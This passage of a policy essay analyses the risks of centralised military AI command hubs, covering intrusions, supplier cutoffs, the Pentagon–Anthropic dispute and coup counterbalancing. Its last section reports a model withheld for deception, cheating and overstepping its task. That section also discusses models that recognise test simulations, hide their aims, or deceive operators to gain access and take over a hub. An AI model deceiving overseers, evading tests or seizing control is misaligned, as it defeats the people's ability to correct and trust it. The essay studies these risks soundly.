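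In both cases the spies gained information but no control. An intruder who reached the supervisors' screens at a hub would similarly learn where every drone and battery was. That could be disastrous in a war, but the intruder could not take over the hub if those screens only displayed information. The danger is far greater if the same login can also approve strikes, send out software or change a lost-link rule. A hub's designers can reduce the risk by giving auditors and supervisors accounts that can read everything but change almost nothing. The power to halt weapons would then need a separate account with its own safeguards.

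The Salt Typhoon hackers also got into all nine companies' networks even though each company ran its own. This supports the objection that splitting control among many separate systems would not stop a strong enough attacker. However, the hackers did not need to act in all nine networks at the same moment, as someone seizing a force would. Companies in the same business often buy similar equipment, too, which may have made it easier to break into several of them.

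### Whether AI helps the intruder or the guard

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so they could secure their own software. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said "the Mythos moment is really a cyber moment", according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. AI agents can also be the attackers, as when OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

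Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and a head start helps them more if they have less to defend. Suppose they get a new model six months before attackers have anything as good, and one team needs two weeks to find and fix the serious flaws in a system. That team can secure 13 systems in those six months. A force with one hub would finish in two weeks, while a force with 50 separate systems would need four teams to finish before attackers catch up.

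This is the best technical argument for guarding one site well, but it treats the hub as a single system. The Army's NGC2 consists of dozens of applications, so securing it could take nearly as much work as securing the 50 separate systems. A fix also has no effect until technicians install it, which they can do quickly in a data center but not on a drone that is keeping radio silence.

A flaw that the defenders miss matters more in a hub, where it may expose the whole force. AI probably helps a well-funded hub more than it helps scattered old systems, as long as the defenders get the better models before attackers do and commanders give them time to use those models. The 2025 memo on NGC2 is a reason to doubt that commanders will allow that time, because a team in a hurry had put off basic protections.

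### Starlink and the power to cut off an army

A supplier has less need than an outsider to hack anything, because it already controls the service it provides. Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, has carried much of the Ukrainian military's communications since 2022, and SpaceX has denied or restricted service several times.

In September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive naval drones toward the Russian fleet in Crimea. Elon Musk refused to extend Starlink coverage there, saying that doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had shut off coverage, but Isaacson later accepted that it had not been active near Crimea.

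In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had intervened more directly in late September 2022 by ordering engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. Soldiers and drones lost their connections, and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian official told Reuters that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine retook the town later in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

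In February 2026, a Starlink restriction helped Ukraine instead. Russian troops had been using smuggled terminals, so SpaceX and the Ukrainian government blocked every terminal in the country that was not on an approved list. Ukrainian forces then retook about 200 square kilometers in five days, according to AFP's analysis of data from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank that linked the advance to the cut-off. Other factors may have contributed, including Russia's restrictions on Telegram, a messaging app its soldiers relied on.

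None of this gave SpaceX command of anyone's weapons. Starlink was a single point of failure for the troops who relied on it, not a single point of compromise. But a supplier that can choose when and where its service fails can still influence a battle. Distributed forces are exposed to this too, since a thousand drones with no central controller could all depend on one satellite network.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

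The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about a hub's software, and Anthropic had much less power than SpaceX. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only AI model cleared for classified work. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare".

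In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop these two limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept them, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without people and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

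The Pentagon's leaders thought officials who answer to voters should set the rules of war. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Michael called the company's limits undemocratic. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a company embedded in military systems could not keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

They also feared a refusal in the middle of a battle. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael describes wondering what would happen if the software stopped working or refused a request during the next raid like it. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to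 either limit.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a "supply chain risk" and ban it from military work, or might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to cooperate. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label. The Pentagon formally applied it in early March under two laws.

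The courts have split. On August 27, the California court ruled for Anthropic on one of the two laws, the one covering the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. It also found that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech. The evidence on control all favored Anthropic, which could not access, alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon had installed, could not see what users asked it, and had no technical way to enforce its two limits. The government no longer argued that the company had a back door, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

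On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other law, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes. This law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it requires no bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well, but reasoned that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law to cover deliberate sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes.

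The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the laws define risk differently. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The case was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

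Together, the rulings show that an AI supplier cannot access the model a military is running today, but it decides what the next one will be like. A military can refuse the next version, but not for long if its rivals keep upgrading. Every AI supplier has this power, so replacing Anthropic did not remove the risk.

### What it cost to depend on one model

Michael has since admitted that the Pentagon was wrong to rely on one model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. He told reporters that the model might have fallen behind its competitors, for instance (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By May the Pentagon had deals with eight AI developers, and Michael promised that it would never again be "single-threaded" on one model.

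The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. Its order in early March allowed 180 days, which ran out at the start of September. On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carries a BBC report, said in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

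How well the replacements work is less certain. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok faster, but he had a decision to defend. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, thought it was still unclear in late October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute. Switching can also weaken oversight. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias at first, because staff would watch for Claude's familiar mistakes while the new model made different ones.

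### When a supplier's refusal protects people

Suppliers can say no in several ways, and some are much more dangerous to a force than others.

| What the supplier does | When the military finds out | Effect during a battle |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to sell for certain uses | Before it relies on the product | None, if it has an alternative |
| Openly trains a model to refuse certain requests | In testing, if the tests include those requests | The model may refuse a request at a bad moment |
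| Cuts off a live service | When the screens go blank | Users lose the service at once |
| Hides a behavior in the next version | Perhaps never | The model could mislead its users or disobey them |

A refusal is most useful as a safeguard if the supplier announces it in advance, limits it to a few uses and gives the military time to find another supplier. Anthropic's two limits largely met these conditions, although an exception that required a phone call during an operation would not have. The reported Starlink cut-off near Kherson met none of them, because one person apparently decided to cut off troops in the middle of an advance. Still, if a general used a hub to attack their own capital, most people would want the supplier to cut the connection.

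But a refusal that is safe for the military may also be ineffective. If a force has four interchangeable suppliers and one refuses a particular use, the force loses little and goes ahead with another company's model. This is roughly what happened in 2026, when other developers accepted "all lawful uses". A refusal is effective only if the military depends on that supplier, and then it can also do real damage.

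The label may have weakened this safeguard further. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk being officially labelled a security threat too. The phrase "all lawful uses" does exclude illegal ones, but the government decides what is legal until a court overrules it, which in a coup might happen too late. Suppliers are therefore a weak check on a leader who misuses a hub, and it would be unwise to design a force that relies on that check.

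### Whether rival forces stop coups

A hub is hardest to protect from lawful superiors, because it is supposed to obey them. Governments have long tried to prevent a related problem, military coups, by building a second armed force alongside the army, such as a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. In theory, plotters who control the army would still have to persuade or defeat the second force.

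*How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin, 2020) uses data on the security forces of 110 countries over 50 years. It finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the regular military with rival forces. But rival forces can also provoke coup attempts, because regular soldiers resent losing money and status to a competitor. The risk is especially high when a ruler creates a new force. A coup that meets armed resistance is also more likely to grow into a civil war.

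These effects pull in opposite directions.

chance of a successful coup = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

About half of all coup attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded, according to a count by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. According to De Bruin, a rival force makes attempts less likely to succeed but more likely to happen in the year the force is created. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a country has a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and so a 2 percent chance of a successful one. A rival force then halves the success rate but triples the chance of an attempt in the year of its creation.

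| | Chance of an attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of a successful coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival force, each year | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Rival force, first year | 12% | 25% | 3% |
| Rival force, each later year | 4% | 25% | 1% |

Over ten years, the rival force cuts the chance of a successful coup from 18 percent to 11 percent, but only if the government survives a more dangerous first year.

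How far this applies to software depends on why rival forces work. A presidential guard is useful because its officers take orders from someone else, have their own careers to protect and would have to be won over separately. A second battle manager could have the same effect if it had its own commanders, weapons, administrators and AI model, but a second copy of Maven under the same program office would not. A human force is also hard to capture whole because its members have mixed loyalties, and half of a militia may desert a plotter. Software lacks this protection, since an attacker who compromised a model could gain control of every copy at once.

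If a government took half of the air force's drones and put them under a new hub, the officers who lost them might resent it and react as the soldiers De Bruin describes did. The handover would also create technical vulnerabilities, because administrators would be moving accounts and permissions between systems. These risks suggest that it is safer to divide a hub before a force depends on it.

The risk of civil war might be greater with machines, because they would lack soldiers' reluctance to fire on each other unless their designers built in a similar restraint.

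A more basic limit of this evidence is that De Bruin studied coups against rulers, whereas many people who worry about a hub fear that a ruler will misuse it. A presidential guard offers no protection against the president and could even help the president misuse the hub, since it may be the most loyal force in the country. Protection then depends on whom the rival force answers to. American state governors command their own National Guard units, for instance, but a president can take those units into federal service. A divided hub would need at least one part that the head of state could not take over so easily.

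### How quickly officials obeyed

The Anthropic dispute also showed, on a small scale, how a government responds to an order from the top. On the afternoon of Friday, February 27, President Trump instructed agencies on social media to stop using the company's products. According to the California court, agencies began to comply the same day, the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude "effective immediately", and by the next week the Treasury, the State Department, the nuclear weapons agency and others had joined in.

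By early May a judge had told the White House to stop, and the final ruling against the order came six months after the post. The courts restrained the government only after most agencies had acted. Officials had little reason to resist an instruction to change software, though many would surely balk at an order to fire on a crowd. Many steps toward misusing a hub would also look as routine as a software change. A leader could replace an administrator, move a program to a friendlier office or drop a second approval to save time, and officials normally follow such orders.

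### A model that failed its alignment tests

Finally, the AI itself could take over the hub. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more willing to go beyond what it was supposed to do to finish a task, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.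 An armed force would want that skill in a battle manager, but the skill would also make a habit of overstepping much more dangerous.

OpenAI's models now work inside Maven, so the company's tests matter to the military, although nothing public suggests that the Pentagon was going to use this model. The decision is encouraging because the tests found a problem and the company gave up a product launch over it. But it also shows that a newer model can be less trustworthy than the one it replaces, so a hub that installed every new version automatically could suddenly get worse.

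A failed test is stronger evidence about a model than a passed one. Suppose 50 models in 1,000 have aims that their developers did not intend, and every sound model passes. If the tests catch 40 of the 50, then 10 of the 960 models that pass are misaligned, or about 1 percent. If the tests catch only 10, then 40 of the 990 that pass are misaligned, or about 4 percent, only slightly below the 5 percent before testing. Nobody knows the catch rate for models that hide their aims, because the results don't show which models hid them successfully.

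Tests can also miss rare errors. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model that handles 10,000 realistic cases without a serious mistake could still make up to 3 in every 10,000. At a hub that receives 6,700 requests an hour from its drones, that would mean up to two serious mistakes an hour.

The hardest thing to test is how a model would behave with real power, which by Carlsmith's rule may differ from how it behaves without any. Testers can build a simulated hub and see whether the model tries to take it over, but a capable model may recognize the simulation. If developers then train the model until it passes, they may remove the bad aims or only the visible signs of them. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of the two happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor OpenAI released in November.

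Jackson argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether to release such a model. For a hub, the military can at least run its own tests. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version of Claude before approving it, using prompts that imitated real work, and Anthropic did not supervise them. Such tests are a good way to find a model's mistakes but a poor way to learn what it would do with control of a thousand drones. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Neomi Rao, one of the appeals judges in the Anthropic case, called the technology "a fundamental black box".

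Designers have more control over what a model can do than over its goals. A model that can propose targets but has no account that can change software, renew permissions or sign orders could still deceive the people who read its proposals. To take command of the force, it would first have to persuade one of them to give it more access.
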